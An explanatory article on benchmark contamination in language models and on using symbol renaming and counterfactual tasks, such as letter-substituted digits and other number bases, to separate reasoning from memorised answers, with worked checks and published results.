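# Renaming symbols to test whether a language model reasons or recalls

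## What contamination is and what renaming is meant to reveal

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, and after each prediction adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the true continuation more probable. The model works on tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts all text into these tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word or a random string breaks into several.

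After pretraining, developers train a model further on smaller, more selective collections. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists what went into OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data anyone can inspect. Pretraining used web pages, code, academic papers and encyclopedias. A middle stage added question-and-answer sites and curated mathematics, and a last stage used example conversations and problems with checkable answers. The later material often resembles exam questions. For example, the curated mathematics includes problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems whose held-out part is a standard test for language models.

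A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the benchmark's questions, their answers or close variants of them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways this happens. Developers collect the benchmark's own files along with the rest of the web; collect blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that repeat its problems; train on sets of questions and answers that resemble it; or deliberately include its questions to raise the score. Only the last requires bad faith, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) treats contamination as likely even when developers act honestly.

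How much harm contamination does depends on what the score is for. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares results on original and paraphrased questions for 47 public models, and finds that contamination raises scores fairly evenly and seldom changes the ranking. It may therefore matter little to someone choosing between two models, but it is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know whether a model can add, plan or work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language, because that depends on both the score and how the model produced its answers.

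### What a model can bring from training

A model asked for 27 + 58 may answer 85 because that exact sum appeared in its training data. This is item memory, the recall of a particular question and its answer. The model may instead answer correctly without recalling this sum, because it trained on a vast number of sums in ordinary decimal digits and became good at sums of that form. This is task familiarity. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) makes a similar distinction about training data. Exact contamination means copies of the test items, and domain-level contamination means items from the same source as the test, as when someone splits a benchmark at random and trains on one half. Item memory requires copies or near-copies of the test items, but training on one half of a benchmark is enough to produce task familiarity with the other half.

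Knowledge attached to names can also raise a model's score, even without contamination. A puzzle might give a dozen Welsh sentences with English translations and ask the solver to infer the grammar and translate a thirteenth. A model trained on plenty of Welsh can simply translate it, so its score doesn't measure its ability to infer a grammar, even if the puzzle is new. Names in technical material can also give away answers. In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) study specifications in TLA+, a formal language in which engineers describe how a system may behave. They cite a specification for a microwave oven that uses the names "door", "radiation" and "DoorSafety". Anyone who knows about microwave ovens can guess from these names what the safety property forbids, without reading the logic.

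Reasoning, in contrast to all of these, needs a narrow definition if a test is to detect it. Here it means using a procedure that works whatever the symbols are called. In column addition, for example, someone who knows the order of the ten digits and the rule for carrying can add just as correctly, if more slowly, when ten letters replace the digits. The definition does not specify what happens inside the model. A procedure learned in training counts, provided that it still works on symbols that the training never used for that purpose.

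### Why outsiders cannot just look

Searching a model's training data would directly settle whether it has item memory of a benchmark, but for most leading models nobody outside the company can do this. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on what they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data was among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on. Outsiders can search the training data of open models such as OLMo 2, but the usual method looks for shared runs of words or tokens, so it finds copies and misses paraphrases and translations.

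Researchers have therefore tried to infer from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Most of these tests rely on the fact that training on a text makes it more probable to the model. The simplest uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to the model, averaged over its tokens. An unusually low value counts as a sign that the text was in the training data. But a plain sentence on a common subject is easy to predict, so it has low perplexity whether or not the model trained on it.

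Shi and colleagues measured how much this matters. They collected texts that OLMo 2 had trained on and texts that it had not, matched them in vocabulary and, where they could, in date and quality, and ran 18 detection methods on them. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen outside text, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The best methods averaged 0.68. Plain perplexity scored 0.56 on pretraining text. It did better on text from the middle stage, at 0.74, mainly because curated mathematics is easier to detect than other material. These methods need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki and Kanoulas, 2026) tested methods that use only the model's written answers and found that they all scored about 0.5.

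Pooling weak evidence over a whole benchmark is of limited help. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) applied three such methods to 25 models and got the right result in 201 of 335 cases. One method raised false alarms when the suspect and comparison texts merely differed in kind, and another needed more data than a benchmark provides.

A negative result is especially hard to read. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, point out that "no evidence" can mean a clean benchmark or a feeble test, and they give a rough formula for telling which. Let *e* be the gap between a detector's average score on seen and unseen items, in units of the standard deviation among unseen items, and let *m* be the number of items tested. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the smallest leaked share that the test will catch four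 times in five is about

2.486 / (*e* × √*m*).

For a weak detector with *e* = 0.2 and a benchmark of 1,000 items, that comes to 39%. A benchmark with a fifth of its items leaked would pass as clean more often than not. The formula is an approximation that Shihab and colleagues found unreliable for small numbers of items.

Detectors that depend on wording can also miss contamination that raises scores. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small open models on Arabic translations of test questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark across many academic subjects, then tested them on the English originals. All four scored higher than versions trained without the Arabic. Mistral rose from 57.7% to 69.0%, while Qwen gained less than three points. A standard probability-based detector, run on the English text, performed below chance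 throughout.

### The renaming argument

Renaming avoids the need to know what the training data contained. The experimenter makes a mapping, a one-to-one table that assigns a new symbol to each old one, and applies it throughout the task. The model then attempts both the original and the renamed version. The renaming drop is the score on the original minus the score on the renamed version. Huang and Zhang (2024) state the usual purpose of renaming in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, where they introduce a planning benchmark with nonsense names as a test of whether models produce plans by matching familiar words and by memorisation.

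1. The original and renamed versions need the same steps, so a solver that relies only on a procedure scores equally on both.
2. What the model remembers from training helps only with the original version, since the training data did not contain the renamed one.
3. So the renaming drop measures how much of the original score came from memory.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold exactly, and a little algebra shows what happens when they do not. Let *P* be the score that the procedure alone would earn and *M* the points that memory adds on the original version. Let *M′* be the points that memory still adds after renaming, and *C* the points that the model loses after renaming for reasons that have nothing to do with memory. The original score is *P* + *M*, the renamed score is *P* + *M′* − *C*, and the drop is

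(*M* − *M′*) + *C*.

The argument takes *C* and *M′* to be zero. Suppose that they are not. A drop of ten points could then be ten points of lost memory, or two of memory and eight of added difficulty. A drop of zero could mean that memory contributed nothing, or that it contributed a great deal and all of it survived. (Treating the parts as separate sums is itself a simplification, since a model may fall back on memory precisely where the procedure fails.)

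Five things can make *C* larger than zero:

- The old names carried helpful meaning, and random strings carry none.
- The new symbols have old meanings that interfere, as when the digit 3 now stands for seven.
- The tokeniser cuts the new symbols into more or stranger pieces. Bisharat and colleagues note that random names take more tokens, so answers more often ran into their length limit.
- The model has extra work to do, because it must look up and keep track of the mapping while it solves the task.
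- The marking depends on names. In one of the TLA+ tasks the checker looks for a property called "TypeOK", a conventional name that a model might guess; after renaming it looks for "Octvcq", which the task description never mentions, and a correct answer fails.

The last of these sounds like a clerical matter, but Bisharat and colleagues traced most of the drop they first measured to it.

Memory can survive renaming, and so make *M′* larger than zero, in two ways:

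- The model converts the new symbols back into the old ones and then recalls the answer.
- What the model retained never depended on the symbols, as with the Arabic questions that raised English scores.

The helpful meaning of a name is hard to classify, because it is also knowledge attached to the name. In the Welsh puzzle, the experimenter wants to remove this meaning, so its loss belongs in *M*. In a specification task, it is less clear that a model should have to work without it. Human readers also understand specifications better when the names mean something, and if a name like "Octvcq" slowed an engineer down, that would not show that the engineer had only been reciting. The experimenter therefore has to decide beforehand which kinds of knowledge count as memory for the question being tested.

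*M* also doesn't distinguish between kinds of memory. If a model adds two random twenty-digit numbers correctly but fails when letters replace the digits, item memory is a poor explanation, because the training data could have contained only a tiny fraction of such sums. Task familiarity, or one of the effects in *C*, is much more likely. A drop after renaming is therefore not enough by itself to show that the model had memorised the test.

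### Where the method comes from

The idea is older than language models. In 1958 Berko, in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, asked children of about four to seven for the plurals of invented words. She reasoned that a child who says "witches" may have memorised the word, but a child who turns the invented "gutch" into "gutches" must have a rule. Of the children tested, 91% could give "glasses" but only 36% could give "tasses" for the invented "tass". The strangeness of an invented word cannot explain that gap by itself, because 91% also gave "wugs" for "wug"; the children lacked a general rule for the "-es" ending. A similar device was later used in automated planning, the search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. McDermott (2000), in *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition*, describes the first contest between planning programs, for which he also wrote problems.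 One was a "mystery" domain that disguised a problem about transporting packages with what *AIPS Competitions*, a short history of the early contests, calls "semantically useless names". Researchers later disguised Blocksworld, a standard block-stacking exercise, in the same way to test language models. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) included such a test in an early study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, and Huang and Zhang compare the disguised version to Berko's test.

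## Telling a renamed task from a changed task

The renaming argument assumes that the original and renamed versions need the same steps. An experimenter can test part of this assumption with an exact condition. Write *x* for a question, *f*(*x*) for its correct answer and σ for the mapping, so that σ(*x*) is the question with every old symbol replaced. The change is a pure renaming if, for every question,

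*f*(σ(*x*)) = σ(*f*(*x*)).

Solving the renamed question gives the same result as solving the original and then renaming the answer. Suppose the mapping turns 2 into K, 7 into R, 5 into B and 8 into T. Then 27 + 58 becomes KR + BT, and adding the letters column by column must give TB, the renamed form of 85.

The mapping must be one-to-one. If 7 and 8 both became R, then 27 and 28 would both become KR, and the question would no longer have a single answer. The same mapping must also apply to the question, any worked examples, the answer key and the program that marks the answers. The TLA+ checker that looked for "Octvcq" broke this requirement.

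Finally, *x* has to include the conventions that an ordinary question leaves unsaid. People who write 27 + 58 don't need to explain that 7 comes after 6, but a question in letters has no answer unless it gives their order. This matters most when the new symbols are also digits. If the mapping swaps 3 and 7, then 3 + 1 = 4 becomes 7 + 1 = 4, which is correct if the question gives the new order of the digits as 0, 1, 2, 7, 4, 5, 6, 3, 8, 9. Without that statement, the right answer to 7 + 1 is still 8, and the condition fails.

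### When the answer itself changes

Other changes keep the symbols but alter the rules. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, the digits stop at 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine. So 7 + 2 gives 0 and carries 1, 2 + 6 + 1 also gives 0 and carries 1, and the answer is 100. The question is written the same way in both bases, so a renaming would have to leave 2, 6 and 7 unchanged and still turn 89 into 100. Replacing symbols one for one can't do that, because 89 has two digits and 100 has three.

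*A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) splits addition in any base into a finite table for adding single digits, which wraps round at the base, and a function that determines the carry. Renaming the ten digits relabels both parts but leaves their structure intact. Moving to base 9 replaces the table of 100 entries with one of 81 and makes carrying start at nine instead of ten. A solver can still add column by column, but has to use the new table and carry rule.

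Renamed tasks and tasks with changed rules both count as counterfactual tasks, and writers often treat them as one method. The best-known study in the field uses both kinds of task.

### Eleven tasks under unusual conditions

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) made counterfactual tasks a standard tool. It describes a task as a function *f*<sub>w</sub> from questions to answers, where the "world" *w* is the set of conditions that determine the right answer. These include the number base for addition and the rules of the language for a programming question. The default world is the one that applies to most examples in ordinary text. A counterfactual world changes a condition but keeps the general procedure. If the questions are about equally hard in both worlds, a lower score in the counterfactual one suggests that the model's skill depends partly on the default conditions.

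In this notation, renaming produces a new world *w′* in which *f*<sub>w′</sub>(σ(*x*)) = σ(*f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*)) for every input *x*, where σ is some one-to-one mapping of symbols. No such mapping exists after a rule change.

Wu and colleagues tested four commercial models from early 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM 2. The main tests included no worked examples. On most tasks, each model answered once directly and once after the instruction "Let's think step by step." The table gives GPT-4's scores in percent with that instruction, except for writing programs, which they tested only without it. The last column shows whether each change meets the equivalence condition.

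| Task | Change | Usual score | Changed score | Does a one-to-one mapping link the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | 98.2 | 38.6–74.0 | No |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | No |
| Writing a program | Same | 82.5 | 40.5 | No |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | Other word orders | 76.0 | 66.0–70.0 | Answer stays the same; words move |
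| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | Largely, of words |
| Placing objects in a room | Compass directions point elsewhere | 98.0 | 9.0–71.0 | Yes, of coordinates |
| Drawing an object in code | Object upside down or turned | 86.0 | 47.0–52.0 | Yes, of coordinates |
| Fingering chords (guitar) | Altered tuning | 42.5 | 10.0–25.8 | No |
| Recalling notes of a melody | Another key | 64.3 | 44.9 | Yes, of notes |
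| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap squares | 87.8 | 53.6 | No |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One rule inverted | 100.0 | 61.0 | No |

In chess, a small difference can separate a renamed task from a changed one. If knights and bishops had swapped both their starting squares and their moves, they would only have exchanged names. Wu and colleagues swapped only the starting squares, which changed which openings were legal. Half of the test openings were legal only under the usual rules and half only under the new ones, so GPT-4's accuracy of 53.6% is barely better than guessing.

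The room task has the largest fall in the table, even though its change satisfies the equivalence condition. With every direction reversed, GPT-4 placed all three objects correctly in 9% of rooms, compared with 16.7% expected from random placement. A score below chance suggests that it often kept to the usual directions. A drop can therefore be hard to interpret even when the change satisfies the condition. Here, "north" and "south" kept their old associations after their meanings were reversed, and the points lost to that interference belong in *C*, the points lost for reasons other than memory.

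### The comprehension check

A model may also fail a changed task because it didn't understand the change. Wu and colleagues therefore paired each task with a comprehension check, a much easier question that comes with the same instructions and has different answers under the original and changed rules. For addition, they asked which number comes after a given one. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20, but a model still working in base 10 will answer 19.

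They asked 200 such questions in each base. Half started from numbers ending in the highest digit, which require a carry, and half from numbers ending in 0, which don't. In base 9, a model that ignores the instruction gets only the second half right and scores 50%. GPT-4 scored 90%, GPT-3.5 77%, PaLM 2 53.5% and Claude 47.5%. PaLM 2 and Claude also scored below 3% on base-9 sums, but they may have been adding in base 10. GPT-3.5 in base 16 is a clearer case of a model that understood the base but added poorly in it, with 95.5% on the check and 17.7% on the sums.

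The check's usefulness depends on what it asks. In the room task, the prompt states the new coordinates of each direction, and the check asks the model to write them down again. GPT-4 scored 100%, but it could have done so by copying. For programming, the check asks for the output of very short commands, such as one that picks the fourth letter of "qrstu". Wu and colleagues concede that this is itself a small programming task, so a model can fail it for more than one reason. GPT-3.5 scored 25.9% on this check, so its fall from 54.0% to 10.6% on the main task is hard to interpret.

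### Addition in five bases

The arithmetic results are the most informative because they cover the same task under several conditions. The table gives GPT-4's scores, in percent, on 1,000 two-digit sums in each base.

| Base | Direct answer | Step by step | Step by step after 16 worked examples | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
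| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, and the other models mostly followed the same order at much lower scores. If closeness to base 10 explained the scores, the models would have done better in 9 and 11. Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by frequency, since bases 8 and 16 are more common. The difference between these bases is stronger evidence than the drop from base 10. Addition takes the same steps in base 8 as in base 9, so added difficulty can hardly explain the 59-point gap, and comparing two changed versions therefore removes much of *C*.

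The comparison does not separate remembering particular sums from being familiar with the task. There are only 3,136 ordered pairs of two-digit base-8 numbers, and the training data could have contained many of their sums. GPT-4's base-8 score also fell by 22 points when it wrote out its working, while its scores in bases 9, 11 and 16 rose. Wu and colleagues suggest that similar falls elsewhere in their results may occur because a model has memorised answers that it cannot derive.

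Worked examples narrowed the gap between base 10 and base 9 but did not close it. Sixteen examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%, and the gains were levelling off by then. Wu and colleagues stress the 11.5-point gap that remained, but it had started at 59.6 points, so about four-fifths of it came from something the examples could supply. A single example helped greatly in base 8 but hurt in bases 11 and 16. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because those two bases use letters as digits.

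They also lengthened the sums from two digits to four. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They attribute the slower decline in base 10 to memorisation, but errors that accumulate column by column would produce much the same pattern. A model that gets two columns right 38.6% of the time should get four right about 15% of the time, which is almost exactly the base 9 result. In the other bases, including base 10, accuracy fell more steeply than this simple calculation predicts. Memorising individual sums is also a poor explanation here, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit decimal numbers.

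Scores under usual and changed conditions also tended to rise and fall together. In SET, GPT-4 found one missing card in 100% of cases under the normal rule and 61% under the altered one. When it had to find two cards, its scores were 24% and 6%. The same pattern held for easy and hard chords, and for most comparisons between stronger and weaker models. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, and that ordinary benchmark scores are still informative. The room task is an exception. GPT-4 had the highest usual score with step-by-step working but some of the worst scores after the change. PaLM 2 improved from 84% to 95% when north and south changed places, which matches the direction of the vertical axis in some common plotting software.

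### Tests on newer models

These numbers are for models from 2023 and don't show what current systems can do. Later work has kept the design; *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), for example, includes a dataset with the same five bases. The closest tests of reasoning models, which write a long chain of working before they answer, differ from the original in several ways.

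*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available reasoning models on addition and multiplication in bases 7 and 10, with one to ten digits per number and 32 attempts at each problem. The base-7 prompts explained the carrying rule. Every model solved every base-10 addition at least once, but an average of 40% of base-7 multiplications remained unsolved after all 32 attempts. This comparison changes the operation as well as the base. The limit of 10,240 tokens per attempt probably also caused some of the failures, since base-7 multiplications used 7,391 tokens on average.

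Their results also depend heavily on the scoring method. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. The model could carry out the procedure but seldom did so correctly. Its single-attempt score alone is not enough to distinguish this unreliability from an inability to add in base 7.

Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, found one cause of such unreliability. They gave small reasoning models questions such as 6 + 3 in base 7, which the models usually worked straight through without checking. When the experimenters forced the answer to begin with a word like "Okay", which tends to lead the model to check and correct its work, scores rose by up to 60%. So a model can lose points in an unfamiliar base because it treats the question as routine.

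Two other experiments changed facts or rules instead of number bases. In *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), models answered questions from data tables whose entries contradicted real-world facts, while the wording of each question stayed the same. GPT-5.4-Mini lost nothing on simple look-ups, 10.13 points on harder questions and 18.92 on the hardest. The altered tables called for the same operations as the originals, so extra steps are a less likely explanation for these losses than for those in a new number base. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave contrary-to-fact rules to two models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. The larger model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and the smaller's from 64.2% to 36.0%. The paper attributes these drops to recitation and cites the models' written working as support, but the scores alone could also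 be explained by added difficulty.

### What the original study could not rule out

Wu and colleagues list several reasons why their scores might be misleading. One is that the changed task may be harder. Base 11 has an extra digit to handle, and base-9 sums are longer on average. A musician asked for a melody in an unusual key may recall it in the familiar key and then shift each note, which takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues reply that a model that needs the extra step may be showing its dependence on the familiar key. That is a fair point about task familiarity, but the extra step still lowers the score for a reason unrelated to memory of the test.

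The researchers also chose the sums differently across bases. Outside base 10, they kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer. In base 9, every such sum involves a carry, whereas about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 do not. This difference cannot explain much of GPT-4's drop, because GPT-4 was almost perfect on the base-10 sums, most of which involve carrying.

The drop in performance will also understate how much a model depends on familiar examples if its training data included the changed version of the task. Nobody outside the companies that train the models knows how often supposedly unusual conditions appear there. Text about base 8 is plentiful, and rotated drawings of common objects probably exist too.

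A model may also be able to undo a superficial change. Wu and colleagues imagine a model that has memorised a logic problem with nine premises about dogs. The experimenter replaces "dogs" with "headphones", which makes the premises false. The model could detect the substitution, change "headphones" back to "dogs" and recall the answer. Wu and colleagues found no good way to prevent this in the logic task, and suggest that it may explain the generally high scores there.

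The main practical difference between renaming a task and changing its rules is whether a remembered answer still helps. Renaming keeps the steps of the solution the same, so a model that reverses the mapping can still use what it remembers. A rule change makes the remembered answer wrong, but it may also make the task harder. For example, a model asked to add in another base can still work in base 10, but it has to convert the numbers, add them and convert the result back. A drop in performance after a rule change is therefore weak evidence about contamination. It is mainly evidence about whether a skill extends beyond its usual conditions.

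### Deciding which kind of change it is

The following steps settle whether a proposed change is a renaming, and which kind the experiment needs.

1. State the question. To find out whether a model remembers particular items or relies on familiar names, use a renaming. To find out whether its skill depends on the usual rules, change a rule.
2. Write down everything that fixes the answer, including conventions that the original leaves unsaid, such as the order of the digits.
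3. Write out the mapping as a table. Check that no two old symbols share a new one, and that no new symbol already has another role in the task.
4. Solve the new questions independently, with a program that reads them and their stated conventions. Compare its answers with the renamed answer key. If they agree on every item, the change meets the equivalence condition on that test set. Renaming the old key without solving the new questions would assume the very thing that needs checking.
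5. Apply the mapping in reverse to the whole renamed task. It should restore the original text exactly. If it does not, the mapping has missed a symbol or merged two.

If some answers disagree and the mapping has no mistakes, the rules have changed. The experiment then needs a comprehension check that a model cannot pass by copying from the prompt, and items whose answers differ under the two rules, because other items make the effect look smaller. On the full set of 164 programming problems, GPT-4 fell from 87.4% to 68.2% when lists were indexed from 1. On the 53 problems where the new rule makes the original solution fail, it fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. Where possible, the experiment should also include two changed conditions of similar difficulty, one common and one rare, such as base 8 and base 9.

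For a renaming, matching answers are not quite enough, since two tasks can share their answers and differ in the work they require. The tools for a further check depend on the subject:

- **Arithmetic.** Give one short program the list of digits as an input, run it on both versions, and compare the carries as well as the results.
- **Code.** Use a parser, which turns a program into a tree of its parts. The two trees should match in everything except names. Then run the tests, because a parser will miss a name that sits inside a piece of quoted text.
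- **Planning.** Run a planning program on both versions. It should solve the same problems with shortest plans of the same length, and each plan should remain valid after translation.
- **Formal specifications.** Run a model checker, a program that explores every state a described system can reach. It should find the same number of states and reach the same verdict on every property.
- **Language puzzles.** No program can confirm that a respelled language still follows its own patterns of sound and grammar, so this check needs rules written by linguists.

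## A worked check on addition with replaced digits

Addition is a good first check because a short program can generate any number of sums and solve them in any notation. The example below uses two mappings. One replaces the digits with letters, which carry less meaning than whole words. The other keeps the digits but gives each one the value of the digit below it, so that 3 stands for two and 0 stands for nine.

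| Value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | q | v | m | d | x | k | r | b | t | h |
| Shifted digits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 |

When letters replace the digits, 58 + 67 = 125 becomes kt + rb = vmk. Column addition starts with t + b, which is fifteen, or vk, so the solver writes k and carries v. Next, k + r + v is twelve, or vm, so the answer is vmk. The carry occurs in the same column as it does with ordinary digits.

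The prompt should state that the numbers are in base ten, list the value of each letter, and ask for the answer in letters. The model should also get the same sums in ordinary digits, with the same length limit and instructions about showing its working. To check that the model understands the notation, the experimenter can ask which number comes next, as Wu and colleagues did for other bases. For example, the number after kh (59) is rq (60). The experimenter should turn off any tool that runs code, because a model could translate the letters and add the numbers with a few lines of Python.

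The ordinary version needs measuring too, because models make mistakes on it. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested several leading 2025 models on random sums with 1 to 100 digits per number, asking for just the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most of the models made some errors by 20 digits.

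The drop also depends on the length of the numbers. Suppose a model gets each column right 99.5% of the time in digits and 90% of the time in letters. On two-digit sums it will score about 99% and 81%, a drop of 18 points. On twenty-digit sums it will score about 90% and 12%, a drop of 78 points, even though its accuracy on each column is the same. The drop therefore means little unless the experimenter reports it separately for each length.

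*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest published version of this check, using ten different letter mappings and numbers of up to 20 digits. When letters replaced the digits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.81% to 7.51%, and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, fell from 99.16% to 55.99%. Both models are now old. Yan and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on more sums in ordinary digits. Its accuracy on such sums rose from 83% to 97%, but its accuracy on sums in letters fell from 0.58% to zero. The improvement was evidently tied to the digits, making this a clear case of task familiarity.

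### The habit answer

In the shifted digits, 27 + 62 = 89 becomes 38 + 73 = 90. A model that ignores the new values and adds as usual will answer 111, the habit answer. This answer shows how the model failed, which a wrong answer in letters does not. Nobody using the shifted digits would write 111, because it would stand for 000.

Other mistakes produce their own distinctive results. The table shows four things a model might do with 38 + 73. In the last column, *s* is the final digit of the true sum in ordinary notation, which here is 9, and counting starts again at 0 after 9.

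| What the model does | Answer | Final digit |
|---|---|---|
| Translates to 27 + 62 but forgets to translate the answer | 89 | *s* |
| Solves the problem correctly | 90 | *s* + 1 |
| Adds by habit | 111 | *s* + 2 |
| Uses the table in the wrong direction | 022 | *s* + 3 |

The final digits follow this pattern for any sum of two numbers, so the four answers always differ. Other mappings don't guarantee this. If a mapping only swaps 3 and 7, the sum 21 + 45 = 66 is unchanged, and a model can get it right by recall.

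The experimenter should work out the habit answer to every question beforehand and count how often the model gives it. A random wrong answer will occasionally match the habit answer on two-digit sums, but this is very unlikely on longer ones. Bie and colleagues' method of sorting errors in ordinary addition is a good example to follow. One of their categories was misalignment, in which a model adds the numbers with one of them shifted sideways. Together, misalignment and borderline mistakes in carrying accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 62.9% of GPT-5's. To count an error as misalignment, they required the first six digits of the answer to match a misaligned sum, and calculated that a random answer would pass about 0.002% of the time. A similar rule would help with long sums in shifted digits, where a model may add by habit and also miss a carry, so its answer only partly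 matches the habit answer.

A model might also give the habit answer because it overlooked the instruction, and the comprehension check helps detect this too. In shifted digits, the number after 60 is 71, because these stand for 59 and 60. A model working by habit will answer 61. If a model answers 71 and still gives 111 for 38 + 73, it understood the new digits but used the old ones to add.

Comparing the shifted digits with the letters isolates this interference, because both versions need the same steps and the same number of look-ups. Yan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on both versions with sums of one to three digits, and it scored 55.43% with letters and 1.30% with shifted digits. In another of their experiments, the same model scored only 29% with letters at these lengths, so its exact accuracy with letters is uncertain, but both figures are far above 1.30%.

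### Leading zeros

In the shifted digits, 95 becomes 06. Software that stores this as a number will shorten it to 6, which stands for five. The experimenter should therefore store and compare all numbers as strings of characters.

Marking programs often delete zeros from the front of an answer, because 0125 and 125 are the same number. Zero is written as q in the letter version and as 1 in the shifted-digit version, where deleting a leading 0 would remove a nine. The program should look for the habit answer before it deletes anything, since removing the leading 1s from 111 would leave nothing.

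One way to avoid these problems is to leave 0 alone and shift only the other nine digits, with 1 standing for nine. But then the final digit no longer distinguishes the correct answer from the habit answer when one of the numbers being added ends in 0. For example, 27 + 60 = 87 becomes 38 + 70 = 98, and the habit answer, 108, also ends in 8.

Prompts that teach the symbols by example should include zero among the numbers to be added. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained small language models on arithmetic in which 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10. The models could not handle problems such as 2 + 6 + 0, although they did better when a different digit was left out instead. They improved after tens or hundreds of examples with zero.

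### MatheMagic

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark in which the familiar answer is usually wrong. It takes simple calculations from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, because models have probably seen them, and applies one of nine changes to each. Some changes alter the meaning of the symbols, for example by exchanging two digits or making + mean multiplication. Others reverse or rotate the digits of each number, add a constant to the result, change its sign or convert it to another base. A random seed selects the calculations and the details of each change, so anyone can generate a new test or reproduce an old one. O'Brien and colleagues used five sets of 405 questions.

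Exchanging two digits is a pure renaming under the equivalence condition, but adding a constant changes the rule. The benchmark's average score combines both kinds of task, so only results reported separately for each change can show how the model handles renaming.

Models either received a statement of the new rule or had to infer it from solved examples. GPT-5's scores, in percent, were:

| Solved examples | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
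|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 83.7 |
| 512 | 87.2 | 96.4 |

With neither the rule nor any examples, GPT-5 could not have known what had changed. It still scored 19.8% because the ordinary answer is right for about a fifth of the questions, so getting those questions right doesn't show whether a model understood the change or added as usual.

O'Brien and colleagues call the habit answer a "reversion error" and count it separately from a "novel error", which is wrong under both the old and the new rules. They analysed the errors Qwen2.5 72B made when given only examples. On most tasks, more examples led to fewer reversions and more novel errors, so the model was increasingly applying the new rule, though not always correctly. Exchanged digits and reversed numbers still produced many reversions after 512 examples. The old values of the digits were harder to override than, for example, a missing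 minus sign.

Two problems in the paper's examples are also useful warnings for anyone building a similar test. The first is that its illustration of reversed numbers turns 10 into 1. Since 100 would also become 1, the mapping is not one-to-one. The second is in a sample prompt that swaps the digits 1 and 7. One of its solved examples gives 10 × 3 as 210. Under the rule, 10 stands for 70 and the product is 210, but the prompt should then write it as 270. The other solved example, 81 − 1 = 80, is correct with or without the swap, and so is 88 as the answer to the prompt's question, 11 + 77. This prompt is only an illustration and may not reflect the real test items, but a program that solved every question under both the normal and the altered rules would have caught all of these problems.

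### Two routes to a right answer

A model can reach vmk in two ways. It can translate kt + rb into 58 + 67, add, and translate 125 back into letters. Or it can compute directly in the letters, using facts such as t + b = vk. Translating works for any set of symbols, and many people would solve the problem that way. But a model that translates still adds in familiar digits, so a correct answer is evidence that it can use a translation table and gives no new information about how it adds.

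The easiest way to tell the routes apart is to read the model's working. A line containing "58 + 67" is good evidence of translation, but its absence is only weak evidence of direct computation, because the model may convert the symbols without writing the digits down. The experimenter can also tell the model not to use ordinary digits or number words and search the working for violations. The model may still translate without showing it, though, and the extra instruction may lower its score.

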